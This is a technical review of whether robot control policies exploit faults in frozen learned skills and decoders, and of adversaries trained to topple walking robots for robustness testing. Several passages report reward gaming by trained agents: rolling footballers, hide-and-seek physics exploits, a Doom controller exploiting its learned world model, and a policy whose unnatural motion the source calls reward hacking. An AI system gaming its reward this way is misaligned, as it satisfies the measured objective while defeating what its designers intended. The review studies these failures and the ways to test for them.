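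Without the barrier, the tennis manager kept most of its success while moving in a jittery way that its designers plainly disliked, which is closer to exploitation than to drift. But the decisive test for exploitation is to block the faulty commands and retrain. Adding the barrier comes close to that test, and it increased success. The jittery style was therefore no better for playing tennis than the smooth one. Training settled on it because it worked well enough and the reward hardly discouraged it.

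Other versions of the system help separate the barrier's effect from those of other components. In addition to sending latent commands, the manager controls the wrist of the racket arm directly, bypassing the skill, because the recordings did not capture wrist movements well. Without this control, forehand success fell to 82.36%, a much bigger loss than from removing the barrier, while torque rose only to 8.85. Wrist control therefore improved accuracy more than the barrier did, but improved the quality of the motion less.

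Zhang and colleagues also tried five existing methods on the same task. Two never learned it, including ordinary reinforcement learning without human motion data. Of the other three, Luo and colleagues' method did best, with 71.85% success on forehands and a torque of 9.76. It too has no barrier, yet it strained the joints less than the tennis manager did without one, so other things besides the barrier evidently affect how hard a robot works its joints.

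Removing a limit ruined box carrying but barely affected tennis, possibly because the tennis manager still started from the prior's mean. When its output was close to zero, the skill received a command that suited the robot's current state. In the box system, the same output produces a command to stand, whatever the robot is doing. The box manager also lost its penalty for extreme commands, whereas Zhang and colleagues mention removing only the barrier and list a small penalty on the size of the tennis manager's output. Nobody has tested these explanations, and differences in the tasks, skills or rewards could matter more.

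### Few clear cases of exploitation

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) contains the most vivid example of a manager getting bad movement out of a frozen skill. The researchers trained the skill on 105 minutes of recorded human football movements, froze it, and then trained managers to play two against two by sending it latent commands of 60 numbers.

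Liu and colleagues' system had a soft limit on the managers' commands. They first trained separate policies on four drills: following a target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target. During football training, a penalty discouraged the managers from sending commands that none of the drill policies would have sent. They removed this penalty in three experiments, each with a population of 16 players. In two of them, the players never learned to run and instead crossed the pitch by rolling on the floor. In the third, the players ran, but moved the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands, which the simulated rules allowed.

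The skill was trained only on human football movements, so this result is evidence against the claim, made for several such systems, that a manager acting through a skill can produce only natural movement. The players earned reward for moving quickly towards the ball, and they could do this by rolling. Liu and colleagues call the rolling and the handling of the ball poor local optima, meaning that no small change improves them, although a very different solution would score higher. Rolling was easier to learn than running, but players trained with the penalty won more often.

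The theory of an optimal manager does not cover this kind of failure, because a manager in training can start exploiting a flaw as soon as doing so beats its previous behavior. If the manager then stops exploring, it may never find the better solution. In a milder example, the simulated footballers in *PhysicsFC* (2025) dribbled almost entirely with one foot. *PhysicsFC* attributes this to the character happening to move the ball with that foot first, which training then reinforced.

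There is little evidence of faults that earn more reward than any fault-free alternative. None of these experiments shows a manager over a frozen learned skill gaining reward from a fault and then losing that reward when the designers remove the fault and retrain. This may be partly because few people look for it. Designers usually remove a limit to show that their system needs it, and a drop in the score is enough to show this.

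Policies without a frozen skill provide many more examples. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that found solutions their designers had not expected. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, players could apply a force to themselves even when they were not touching the ground. The seekers learned to stand on boxes and ride them to where the others were hiding. The hiders learned to push ramps through the wall at a certain angle so that the seekers could not use them. In another case, researchers removed the rule that ended an episode when a humanoid's body dropped too low. The robot fell over at once and learned to propel itself along the ground with its hips.

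These accounts show that training finds glitches in physics simulators, but not whether a skill would have prevented a policy from exploiting them. A skill that moves only in human ways might never push a ramp at the necessary angle, or it might do it easily. A skill can make some difference, though. In *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024), a policy with no separate skill scored higher on stairs than a two-layer system but moved much less naturally, which the paper calls reward hacking.

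Another case in the same collection comes from David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained a network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a small controller to play inside the imitation. The controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from ever firing. Dharna and colleagues recount that this took advantage of errors in the imitation, and that such a policy fails in the real game. The case is close to that of a manager exploiting a skill, because an optimizer exploited a learned network by taking it away from its training data.

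Exploiting errors in an imitation of a game earns points only inside the imitation, so the trick stops working as soon as the controller plays the real game. But the robot's body actually performs a skill's faulty movement. If the simulator has the physics right, a robot that gains speed by sliding will also do so on a real floor, and the fault will not show up in the reward.

### What an ablation leaves open

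Even when removing a limit changes the results substantially, the ablation does not show why. Removing a limit changes both the commands the manager can use while it learns and the commands it uses afterwards. The box manager may have failed because the skill responded badly to its final commands, or because strange commands early in training kept it from discovering how to lift a box. In the second case, limiting commands only during early training might fix the problem.

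Testing each trained manager both with and without the limit would help to separate the two. For example, Zhang and colleagues could confine their unlimited tennis manager's commands to the barrier without retraining it. If the robot still returned as many balls and moved smoothly, the unusual commands were not useful. If it returned far fewer, this manager depended on them, even though another manager could do better without them. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Sleiman and colleagues report such a test.

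Counting out-of-range commands is no substitute, because a command outside the training data can still produce useful behaviour. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) describes a method that searches the inputs of frozen controllers for behaviour beyond their training. In one test, a simulated humanoid gets over a hurdle by using its body for support. If a manager discovered the same trick during training, its commands would be far outside the range, but few designers would call the result a fault.

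Ablations are also weak evidence about the worst case. An average torque of 12.53 could come from steady moderate strain or from long gentle stretches broken by violent jerks, which are more likely to break a gearbox. The managers in these experiments were optimized for reward, not for finding the skill's worst failure. A manager with a different reward might send commands that none of them tried, so even a flawless ablation would not bound what the skill can do.

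These ablations also don't show how an unlimited manager behaves on a real robot. Zhang and colleagues' robot played 20 rallies against people, and they compared it with versions trained without varied ball physics or without sensor noise, but not with the version that had no barrier. Sleiman and colleagues ran only their full system on hardware, and Yin and colleagues removed their limit only in simulation. It makes sense not to risk an expensive robot on a manager known to be jerky, but such a manager could do either better or worse on hardware than in simulation. A fault that depends on a simulator glitch would disappear on a real floor, while rapid shaking that is barely penalized in simulation might overheat a motor within minutes.

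Sleiman and colleagues' hardware trials also show that limiting the commands does not necessarily keep the strain on the robot within safe limits. With clipping in place, their robot carried a 7-kilogram box, within the range of weights used in training, in two of three attempts. But three of its joints exceeded their rated torque during the task, the waist by 16%. With 8 kilograms it failed all three times, and the runs ended when the robot overheated and shut down or when the operators stopped it first.

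## Policies that steer learned action decoders

More evidence about loosened limits comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings without new trials. In one common design, engineers first train a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into realistic samples, to reproduce the recorded actions. They then freeze this model as a decoder and train a policy to choose its input numbers. The policy acts as the manager and the decoder as the skill, except that most of these decoders produce only one or a few motor actions before the policy chooses again.

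The recordings contain outcomes only for actions that somebody tried, so a policy that strays from those actions relies on guesses about what will happen. The decoder is supposed to keep the policy close to the recorded actions.

### How PLAS works

Zhou, Bajracharya and Held (2020), in *PLAS*, built an early version around a pair of networks called a conditional variational autoencoder. The encoder reads a state s and a recorded action a, and outputs a normal distribution q over latent vectors z. The decoder reads s and a sample of z, and tries to reproduce a. Training maximizes

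E[log p(a | s, z)] − KL(q(z | s, a) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, and it keeps the encoder's output close to the prior, a standard normal distribution. After training, a z drawn from the prior can be decoded into a plausible action for state s. PLAS instead uses a policy to choose z.

The model's probability for an action is an average over the prior:

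p(a | s) = ∫ p(a | s, z) p(z) dz.

Latents that the prior often produces must therefore decode, on average, to actions that are common in the recordings. Unlikely latents contribute so little to this average that almost any output for them would fit the data equally well. They also rarely occur in training, so the decoder extrapolates when it decodes them.

Zhou and colleagues therefore limit each number in z to between −2 and 2, or within two standard deviations of the prior's mean. The resulting box only roughly matches the region where draws from the prior fall. If z has 12 numbers, 57% of draws fall inside the box, so the limit excludes many familiar latents. It also allows unfamiliar latents near the corners, which are 6.9 units from the centre. About three draws in a million fall at least that far out.

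They also tried limits of 0.5, 1 and 3 on recordings of simulated walking robots. A limit of 2 worked well in most cases, but 0.5 was best for two of the datasets. In another experiment, an extra network added a correction to each decoded motor command, which let the policy depart from the recorded actions by a controlled amount. Motor commands range from −1 to 1. The table gives scores for recordings of a half-trained policy, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert.

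| Largest correction | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 44.6 | 64.8 | 66.9 | 62.1 | 39.2 |
| One-legged hopper | 32.9 | 35.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 39.3 | 41.3 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 40.4 |

Small corrections raised the walker's score by half, so unfamiliar actions are evidently not inherently bad. But corrections of 0.2 ruined the hopper's performance. Zhou and colleagues think that large corrections do harm because the policy then relies on bad estimates of its actions' value.

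### Decoder errors and value errors

An offline policy cannot try an action and observe the return, so it relies on a value estimator, a second network Q̂(s, a) trained on the recordings to predict the return. The policy chooses the latent z to maximize Q̂(s, D(s, z)), where D is the decoder. The decoder may turn an unusual latent into an action unlike those in the recordings, and the value estimator may overestimate its return.

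An overestimate can spread during training. The estimator Q̂ is trained to match r + γQ̂(s′, a′), where s′ is the next recorded state and a′ is the action the policy would take there. If Q̂ overrates a′, the error passes into the estimate for the action that led to s′, and the policy shifts towards both actions.

Papers in this field use the word "exploit" for both networks, but the consequences differ. A policy that finds an overrated action gains only predicted reward. The robot's real return is lower than predicted, so this counts as drift, as it did for the maze planner. But a faulty action from the decoder can bring real reward, and then the policy is exploiting the decoder.

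Zhou and colleagues compared value estimates with actual returns over 50 episodes of the walker task. PLAS's estimates had no strong bias in either direction. Another method, which used a penalty to keep its policy near the data, greatly overestimated its returns.

### Closing off the unlikely latents

Akimov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Let Offline RL Flow*, argue that a policy like the one in PLAS can exploit the latent space by moving to regions that decode to unfamiliar actions. They replace the autoencoder with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that pairs every action with exactly one latent. Their flow spreads the recorded actions evenly over a cube whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and the policy's output cannot leave that cube.

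They tested this by returning to normally distributed latents with no limit. Performance on the half-cheetah fell substantially, although the two kinds of flow fitted the recordings almost equally well, so the decoder's average quality was not the problem. When they restored limits on the normally distributed latents, the best limit for the walker was 3, 2 or 1, depending on the dataset, but latents distributed uniformly over a cube did better than any of these.

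Across nine walking datasets, Akimov and colleagues' method averaged 81.9 and PLAS averaged 57.8. About three quarters of that gap comes from two datasets on which PLAS scored around 3. The two methods also use different learning algorithms, not just different decoders. The algorithm underlying Akimov and colleagues' method scored 76.2 without a decoder, so the decoder's own contribution looks much smaller than the gap.

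Spreading latents evenly over a cube cannot completely rule out unfamiliar actions. Because the cube is connected, a continuous decoder maps it to a connected set of actions. If the recorded actions in some state fall into two separate groups, such as steering left or right around a post, some latents must decode to actions in between, which steer into the post. The decoder can confine these latents to a region so small that random draws almost never land in it, but a policy can choose from that region every time.

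### Steering diffusion and flow policies

Many current robot policies are diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into an action. Flow policies also turn noise into an action, by following a learned velocity field. If this process adds no further randomness, the action depends only on the state and the initial noise, so the noise can serve as a latent command.

Wagenmaker and colleagues call their method of choosing this noise DSRL. According to *OGPO* (2026), it learns from records of the state, the noise, the reward and the next state. In some cases, DSRL raised a robot's success rate from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 practice episodes. The real rewards from practice correct overestimates, but practice would also reinforce any faulty action that happened to work. We can't tell from a success rate whether the gain came from familiar actions or strange ones.

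*ReFORM* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) trains the decoder on noise drawn uniformly from a ball, then trains a second network to choose noise inside the same ball. If a step in generating the noise would leave the ball, the method cancels the outward part of the movement. Because the noise stays in the original region, the decoder cannot produce an action outside its original range, a guarantee that *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "nice and simple".

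A version with unbounded normal noise "does not learn anything" on a cube-moving task. When the researchers restored a boundary around the noise, containing between 10% and 90% of its probability, the results depended heavily on the boundary's size.

The guarantee restricts the policy to actions the decoder can produce, including its mistakes, but doesn't limit how often the policy chooses each one. *ReFORM* proves that a policy can stay within the permitted range and still diverge from the recorded behaviour by any amount. The failure bound for managers therefore gives no protection here, because nothing limits K, the factor by which the policy can make a rare episode more likely.

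Im, Kolobov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies*, move the latent in the direction that raises its estimated value. When the latents were normally distributed and had no limit, they kept growing during training and success fell. Limiting each number in the latent to between −2 and 2 also hurt performance, because the policy often got stuck at the limit, where the learning signal fades. Their method instead fixes the latent's length. The growth of the unlimited latents is direct evidence that optimization pushes latents into improbable regions, though it does not show how strange the decoded actions were.

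Im and colleagues also trained real robot arms on four tasks, with 50 human demonstrations each. On the task of plugging in a light bulb, their offline version of DSRL succeeded in none of 20 trials, worse than the same kind of decoder without steering. They attribute this failure to value errors. Offline DSRL trains one network to estimate the value of actions, then a second to copy those estimates for latents. The second network's estimates can be roughly accurate but still give the wrong direction for increasing value, and the policy follows that direction.

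### False peaks among familiar actions

Even with a perfect decoder, a policy could still exploit errors in the value estimator. *LASER* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a simple two-dimensional navigation task. The latents stayed within the permitted region, but the agents still got stuck against a wall because the policy relied on an incorrect value estimate when it chose the highest-valued action.

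Adding random noise to the actions used in training the estimator removed the false peak, but the policy was still poor. What worked was a bonus for entropy, or randomness, in the choice of latents. With a bonus of weight α, the best policy for a given estimator has a density proportional to

exp(Q̂(s, z)/α)

over the permitted latents. A high estimate then makes a latent more likely without making it certain.

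This also limits how strongly the policy can favour any one latent. If the estimated values in a state differ by at most R, no latent is more than exp(R/α) times as likely as under uniform sampling. *LASER* sets 1/α to 10, so the factor is at most 2.7 when R is 0.1 but can reach 22,000 when R is 1. The limit applies to a single choice, and these factors multiply over an episode.

With the same settings throughout, *LASER* came within 5% of the best method's success rate on 34 of 40 combinations of task and dataset. Keeping to the recorded range still does not guarantee safety, according to the paper, because recordings may contain unsafe actions and decoders make errors.

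### What the decoder costs

A decoder can also prevent a policy from taking good actions. Swaminathan and Hazra (2026), in *SPAARS*, argue that compressing actions into fewer numbers loses precision, which puts a ceiling on performance. Let ε be the decoder's typical error in reproducing an action, and L the most that the optimal return can change per unit of change in the action. They derive

best return with any action − best return through the decoder ≤ Lε/(1 − γ).

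With γ at 0.99, an error that lowers the score by up to 0.02 points per step could lower it by up to 2 points in total. The bound assumes that the recordings cover near-optimal actions well enough for ε to describe the decoder's error on them. It is only an upper limit, so a given decoder may cause no loss.

SPAARS first explores through the decoder, then lets a second policy send motor actions directly. In a simulated kitchen, it completed an average of 3.3 of four subtasks, compared with 3.0 for a method that works only through a decoder. SPAARS started with a trained latent policy and the other method did not, so the difference does not isolate how much the decoder limits performance. On the hopper and walker, SPAARS scored 92.7 and 102.9, compared with 66.3 and 78.3 for a method trained without new practice.

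Swaminathan and Hazra describe exploration through the decoder as "safe by construction" if the demonstrations are safe. That protection ends when the second policy takes over. In one version of SPAARS, the value estimator determines when this happens, so overestimating an action's value could switch the decoder off. The method reduces this risk by requiring a clear advantage and agreement among several estimators before switching.

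### Latents that no action can realize

In *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (Ki, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a latent stands for a change in the scene. An encoder I compares two moments in a video and outputs z = I(s, s′). The researchers can therefore learn latents from videos with no record of the motor actions, and train a decoder on the few videos that do have one. A policy may then request a change that the robot cannot make from where it is. The realization error measures this:

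δ(s, z) = the smallest distance between z and I(s, s′), over all states s′ that the robot can reach from s.

In a simulated cube task, Ki and colleagues took latents that the robot could realize from one state and searched for ways to realize them from other states. In 73% of cases, the search found no way to bring the error below their threshold. A finite search can miss a solution, so the true share of unrealizable latents may be lower. Points halfway between two realizable latents were often unrealizable too.

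The next experiment compared two ways of improving a policy: moving its latents towards the highest estimated value, and imitating only the recorded latents with high estimated values. With the same type of policy network, imitation raised success from 5% to 49% in a maze, from 5% to 62% with one cube, and from 7% to 29% in a scene with several objects.

In another maze test, the researchers gradually weakened the penalty that kept a value-maximizing policy near the data. They decoded each latent the policy chose, ran the action, encoded the resulting change and compared the two latents. As the penalty weakened, the mismatch grew and success collapsed. This is good evidence of drift because they measured both the departure from the data and the physical result.

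However, staying closest to the data did not always work best. Drawing several latents from an imitation policy and keeping the one with the highest estimate succeeded 89% of the time in the maze but only 33% with the cube.

Ki and colleagues prove that a better latent policy is also better in the physical world under four conditions: the policy uses only recorded pairs of state and latent, each pair leads to a single outcome, the environment is deterministic, and the decoder is ideal. The best latent policy is also the best physical policy among those that keep to the recorded actions, if the reward depends only on the states before and after. This condition on the reward matters for faults. For 95% of sampled outcomes, they found at least two substantially different action sequences with nearly the same result. If one sequence is gentle and the other violent, the two can share a latent,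 in which case the policy cannot choose between them.

### How far this applies to skills that run for many steps

The argument about unlikely latents applies however long a decoder runs. If a walking skill is trained on latent commands from some distribution, its behavior is just as unconstrained for commands outside that distribution. The latent barrier in the tennis system addresses the same problem.

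Guarantees about single actions carry over less well to a running robot. They concern which actions are familiar in a given state, and offline training uses only recorded states, but the robot can reach others. If a manager holds a command for two seconds and the skill acts 50 times a second, that command leads to 100 motor actions, and the last may come in a state far from any in the data.

Feedback during execution could make a low-level controller either more or less robust to bad commands. Im and colleagues' decoder produces five actions at once and cannot react until the robot has carried them out. The kitchen version of SPAARS is closer to a walking skill, because its decoder reads the current state at every step while the latent stays fixed. A skill trained by reinforcement learning may also have practised recovering from pushes and stumbles, which a decoder trained to copy successful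 demonstrations has not. Such a skill might recover from a bad command that would make a decoder fail, or it might keep following the command until the robot falls.

The evidence about value errors probably carries over least. Managers trained in a simulator receive real rewards from it, so trials can expose an overestimate. Without its barrier, the tennis manager kept most of its success, while the *ReFORM* policy without a boundary learned nothing. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast is consistent with value errors causing much of the collapse in offline training. Real rewards do not always prevent collapse, however, since the managers in *VisualMimic* received them and still collapsed without a limit.

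## Adversaries trained to make walking robots fall

Researchers usually attack a skill by training an adversary, a network that earns reward when the robot fails. The adversary disturbs the frozen skill, for example by changing the speed command, altering the sensor readings or pushing the robot's body.

*Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto, 2022) describes one of the simpler early attacks. It multiplied the torque of each joint by its own constant, and an evolutionary algorithm searched for the constants that most reduced the walking reward. Errors of 30% or more badly disrupted the walk of a simulated four-legged "ant", but errors of up to 50% made no difference to a simulated humanoid. The paper suggests that the humanoid had fallen so often in training that it had learned to avoid falling. The attack was also weak, because a constant error cannot respond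 to what the robot is doing.

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained adversaries that respond to the robot. They attacked two walking controllers for the quadruped ANYmal. The simpler controller is a small network that senses only the robot's own body. The stronger one also has a memory and reads the height of the ground at 208 points. It had already been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition, and rarely failed in the real world.

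### Rewarding falls

The adversary in this study has parameters θ, with θᵢ for the weights in layer i, and maximizes

E[Σ γᵗ(−aliveₜ + hₜ)] − λ · ‖θ₁‖ · ‖θ₂‖ · …

The term aliveₜ is 1 until the robot falls or knocks its body against something, so the adversary loses a point at every step before a failure. The hints hₜ add reward when the robot tilts, shakes or exceeds its torque limits. The last term penalizes large weights, which stops the adversary's output from changing sharply when the robot's state changes slightly. Without it, the adversary tended to flip each disturbance between its two extremes, which real sensor errors seldom do.

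The adversary's success depended heavily on its reward. With the full objective, training converged after 240 iterations. It took 650 iterations without the hints for tilting and shaking, and 720 without the torque hint, but both versions still made the robot fall. When Shi and colleagues instead rewarded the adversary with the negative of the skill's own training reward, it never caused a fall.

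Most of a walking robot's reward depends on things like matching the commanded speed and sparing the motors. Suppose a robot that walks badly loses one point per step. If it stays up for 500 steps, it loses 500 points, but if it falls after 50 steps, the episode ends and it loses only 50. An adversary that gains whatever the robot loses therefore scores higher by making it walk badly for longer than by making it fall. If even training on the exact opposite of the skill's reward fails to produce falls, a high-level policy with an ordinary task seems unlikely to look for them unless falling raises its own reward.

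Training an adversary takes fairly little compute. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2025 attack on simulated walking controllers for the quadrupeds ANYmal and Aliengo. The controllers trained for 100,000 steps and the adversary for 2,000, so engineers with enough compute to train a skill probably have enough to train an adversary against it.

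### Random tests and directed search

Shi and colleagues first compared their adversary with four standard tests on the simple controller. The robot walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second, and each test pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. The tests used a constant random push, a random push that changed every two seconds, a push of maximum strength that changed direction every two seconds, and a single shove lasting 0.2 seconds. None caused a failure in 1,000 trials. The learned adversary, with the same limit on force, caused a failure every time.

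At 95% confidence, zero failures in 1,000 trials rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%, because a skill that fails 0.3% of the time would still pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time. If the four tests shared the trials equally, the limit for each is about 1.2%. These limits apply only to pushes drawn in the same way as those in the tests.

The comparison slightly favored the adversary, because it could change its push at every control step and the random tests could not. Shi and colleagues partly addressed this by training a similar controller under random pushes that changed five times a second. This controller withstood stronger pushes than one without that training, but a learned adversary still made it fall.

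A later experiment on the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, compares random disturbances and a learned adversary on more equal terms. In *Keep on Going*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues let both alter the same quantities, including sensor readings and motor actions, within the same limits. The tasks were walking over rough terrain and imitating recorded movements.

| How the controller trained | Success under random disturbances | Success under the learned adversary |
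|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0% |
| Learned adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

A controller that succeeded 94.4% of the time under random disturbances failed every time when an adversary chose disturbances of the same size. However, the adversary received simulator data that the walking controller never got, according to a fuller account of the work, *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (2025).

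People did slightly better than the random tests. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simple controller in simulation. The volunteers used joysticks to push the robot with up to 100 newtons on each axis and to override its sideways and turning commands, within limits of 0.5 metres per second and 0.5 radians per second. After learning the system, each had five minutes to make the robot fall, and three succeeded. Their robots stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds under attack. A trained adversary that could change its attack only five times a second, and had no access to the joint readings, needed 1.38 seconds.

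The contest gives little evidence of how good people could become at this, because they had only five minutes each while the adversary had a whole training run. But if a laboratory let a hundred roboticists try its new controller for five minutes each, 97 would report that they couldn't knock it over.

Random testing is enough to expose falls in some skills. *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) reports 21 falls in 1,024 simulated 30-second runs under randomly sampled speed commands. A skill that falls in 2% of ordinary runs needs repair first, and training an adversary against it becomes useful once random tests find no falls.

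### Commands alone

The result in Shi and colleagues' study that is most relevant to managers concerns the stronger controller. The adversary could disturb the robot in three ways. It could command forward and sideways speeds of up to 0.5 metres per second in either direction, and turning speeds of up to 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) per second. It could add an error of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its orientation. It could also apply a force of up to 15 newtons to the feet, roughly the weight of 1.5 kilograms. Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so fully reversing the turning command took at least 0.4 seconds.

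They trained separate adversaries to use different combinations of commands, orientation errors and pushes. No adversary limited to one of these channels made the robot fall, but those with any two or all three did.

A manager, like the command-only adversary, controls only the commands. That adversary could read everything the skill reads and was rewarded specifically for falls, but it did not topple the robot. This is stronger evidence for relying on a well-trained skill than a demonstration or a random test could provide.

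A search that finds no weakness does not prove that none exists. Shi and colleagues report only success or failure for each combination, not how many adversaries they trained. They also observe that each training run tends to settle on a single strategy, so another run might have found a different one.

The commands will also rarely be the robot's only difficulty. Motion capture showed that ANYmal's orientation estimate was at times wrong by almost 3 degrees even on a flat indoor floor, and the errors grow on rough or slippery ground. *SafeFall* (2025), a study of how to limit damage when humanoids fall, notes that real falls usually combine several faults, such as sensor drift and an outside force. A manager's command could therefore combine harmfully with a fault that the manager didn't cause. This should happen less often than under attack, because the adversary deliberately timed the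 commands and the faults to fit each other.

Replacing the learned controller with a conventional one would not necessarily help. Shi and colleagues also attacked a model predictive controller, which plans movements from the equations of motion, under the same limits on a simulated Unitree A1 quadruped. Commands and orientation errors together were enough to make it fail.

### Wider and faster commands

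That experiment allowed a narrower range of speeds than many managers can command. *PROOF* (2026) trained a legged robot on commands of up to 1.2 metres per second, and *ReLoco* (2026) tested the humanoid Tiangong 3.0 at higher speeds.

| Commands | Forward (m/s) | Sideways (m/s) | Turning (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary of Shi and colleagues | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| *PROOF*, in training | 0 to 1.2 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
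| *ReLoco*, walking on the real robot | −0.8 to 1.6 | −0.8 to 0.8 | −3 to 3 |

These are different robots, so a speed that is risky for one may be easy for another. Still, a result for turning at 0.5 radians per second is little evidence of what happens under a manager that may command 3. The *ReLoco* ranges also apply to each direction separately. When the robot walked forward and turned at once, the testers limited turning to 1 radian per second, so a manager that commanded the maximum forward and turning speeds together would go beyond the tests. The humanoid walked and ran outdoors under random commands for about ten minutes without falling, which is encouraging, but the test was short.

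Some designers treat high speed as a separate risk. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) limits its robot to velocities between −0.5 and 1.0 metres per second in normal use. An operator has to switch on a fast mode before the robot accepts commands between −1.5 and 3.0 metres per second.

The adversary can also change its command 50 times a second, whereas *PROOF* holds each command for four to eight seconds during training. But a new training command in *PROOF* can jump from standing to full speed at once, while the adversary's limit on the rate of change prevents such jumps. A manager with no such limit could make large jumps 50 times a second, which neither the training nor the adversary covers.

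A walking skill can perform badly when its commands are erratic. Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025), in *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, built a two-legged robot 70 centimetres tall. In simulation, they commanded it to walk forward at 0.5 metres per second and added random noise to the commanded speeds. They increased the noise in the linear speeds from 0.1 to 0.7 metres per second and increased the turning noise with it. The table gives the success rate over 100 runs at each noise level.

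| Turning noise (rad/s) | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 98% |
| 1.0 | 79% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 34% | 85% |
| 2.0 | 12% | 73% |

Here, commands alone were enough to make the skill fail, and nobody had to search for them. A manager that sent similarly jittery commands could make this robot fall by accident. If the failures reduced the manager's reward, that would be drift. The result does not contradict the one for ANYmal, because the commands varied over a much wider range and the robot had two legs instead of four. But it suggests that the ANYmal result depends heavily on the narrow limits on commands.

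Adversarial training made this robot far more tolerant. Maslennikov and colleagues trained the skill for 1,000 iterations, then alternated five times between training an adversary for 200 iterations and training the skill for 200. The adversary altered the commanded speeds and the robot's sense of which way is down, and applied forces to the feet. If the skill trained without an adversary stopped at 1,000 iterations, some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

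Training can also cover extreme commands without an adversary. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) sets 20% of its quadruped's training commands to the maximum speed in all three directions at once. This reaches the corners of the command range, which uniform sampling rarely does, but it does not search for harmful sequences of commands.

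### Movements as commands

Some skills take a reference motion, a series of poses for the robot to imitate, as their command. These motions can also topple a robot. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Locomotion and Motion Imitation for Humanoid Policy Learning*, used one policy for the legs of a full-size humanoid, the Unitree H1-2, and another for its arms and waist. They wanted the legs to keep walking whatever the arms did.

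Shi, Liu and colleagues first tried training the upper body as an adversary. With no constraints on it, the upper body ended episodes early or struck the legs, so the legs learned little. They then searched over the commands given to the upper body's network instead of over its weights. They played recorded human movements through the upper body, timed how long the robot stayed up during each, and sorted the movements from easiest to hardest. The legs then practised against a small group of movements at a time. If the robots lasted at least 80% of the maximum time on average, training moved to a harder group, and otherwise it went back to easier ones. To train the upper body, they swapped the roles and gave the legs difficult speed commands.

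Before this practice, the walking robot inevitably fell. The movements came from a general library of human motion and weren't designed to knock over a robot, so a high-level policy choosing arm movements for an ordinary task might choose the same ones.

The movements that will cause a controller to fail are sometimes predictable. *OneSteer* (2026) describes a humanoid controller whose predictions vary more for some reference motions than for others. Of 7,884 recorded clips, 90% of the 2% with the most variation (about 158 clips) led to failure. A list of such clips could help an attacker choose commands or a designer block them.

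### Stairs and a real robot

Adversaries that can sense the terrain use it to make robots fall. In simulation, one of Shi and colleagues' adversaries turned the robot so that it stood awkwardly at the edge of a flight of stairs, then made it fall. On flat ground, the adversary attacked immediately, without turning the robot first. A manager that guides a robot through a building also decides where and at what angle the robot reaches the stairs.

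The humanoid adversary found a similar weak point. Zhang, Cao and colleagues penalized it slightly for each step on which it interfered, so that it would learn when to interfere. It did not disturb the robot on flat ground, but a brief disturbance as the robot was about to climb was enough to make it fall. The adversary also interfered more often on difficult terrain than on easy terrain, and more often during dancing than during simple walking.

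To test whether these faults exist outside a simulator, Shi and colleagues ran an attack on a real ANYmal on flat ground. They used only commands and orientation errors because they could not reproduce the simulated pushes accurately. With errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance in both simulation and reality, and the test stopped automatically before the robot hit the floor. With errors of up to 2 degrees, it stayed up in both. This agreement makes it unlikely that the adversary had merely found a glitch in the simulator's physics.

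### Retraining against the adversary

Successful attacks can also be used as training data. Shi and colleagues continued training the stronger controller in simulation, where each robot had a 5% chance of facing the adversary instead of the usual random disturbances. They kept this share low because too many attacks can make a robot overcautious. They then trained a new adversary against the retrained controller and allowed it orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The new adversary failed in simulation and on the real robot, even when an operator also shoved the robot.

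On the terrains measured, the extra robustness barely increased joint torque or the error in following speed commands. Average joint torque rose by at most 0.42 newton metres, and on rough ground it fell by 1.76. The speed error grew by at most 0.008 metres per second.

A new adversary is a much harder test than a replay of the old one. For example, the simple controller's first adversary could push toward only one side. After retraining, a second adversary that could push both ways made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing toward the side that the first had never used. In another experiment, the controller's original training had included pushes only from roughly the front and back. The first adversary found a weakness to pushes toward the left. Retraining fixed it, but the controller was still vulnerable to pushes toward the right. Strengthening both sides took a second round of attack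 and retraining.

The stronger controller's resistance to a second attack is impressive, but the result depends on what the attacker's search found, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee finding every weakness. The humanoid's 95.7% success rate in Zhang, Cao and colleagues' table is weaker evidence if it was measured against the same adversary that the controller had trained against.

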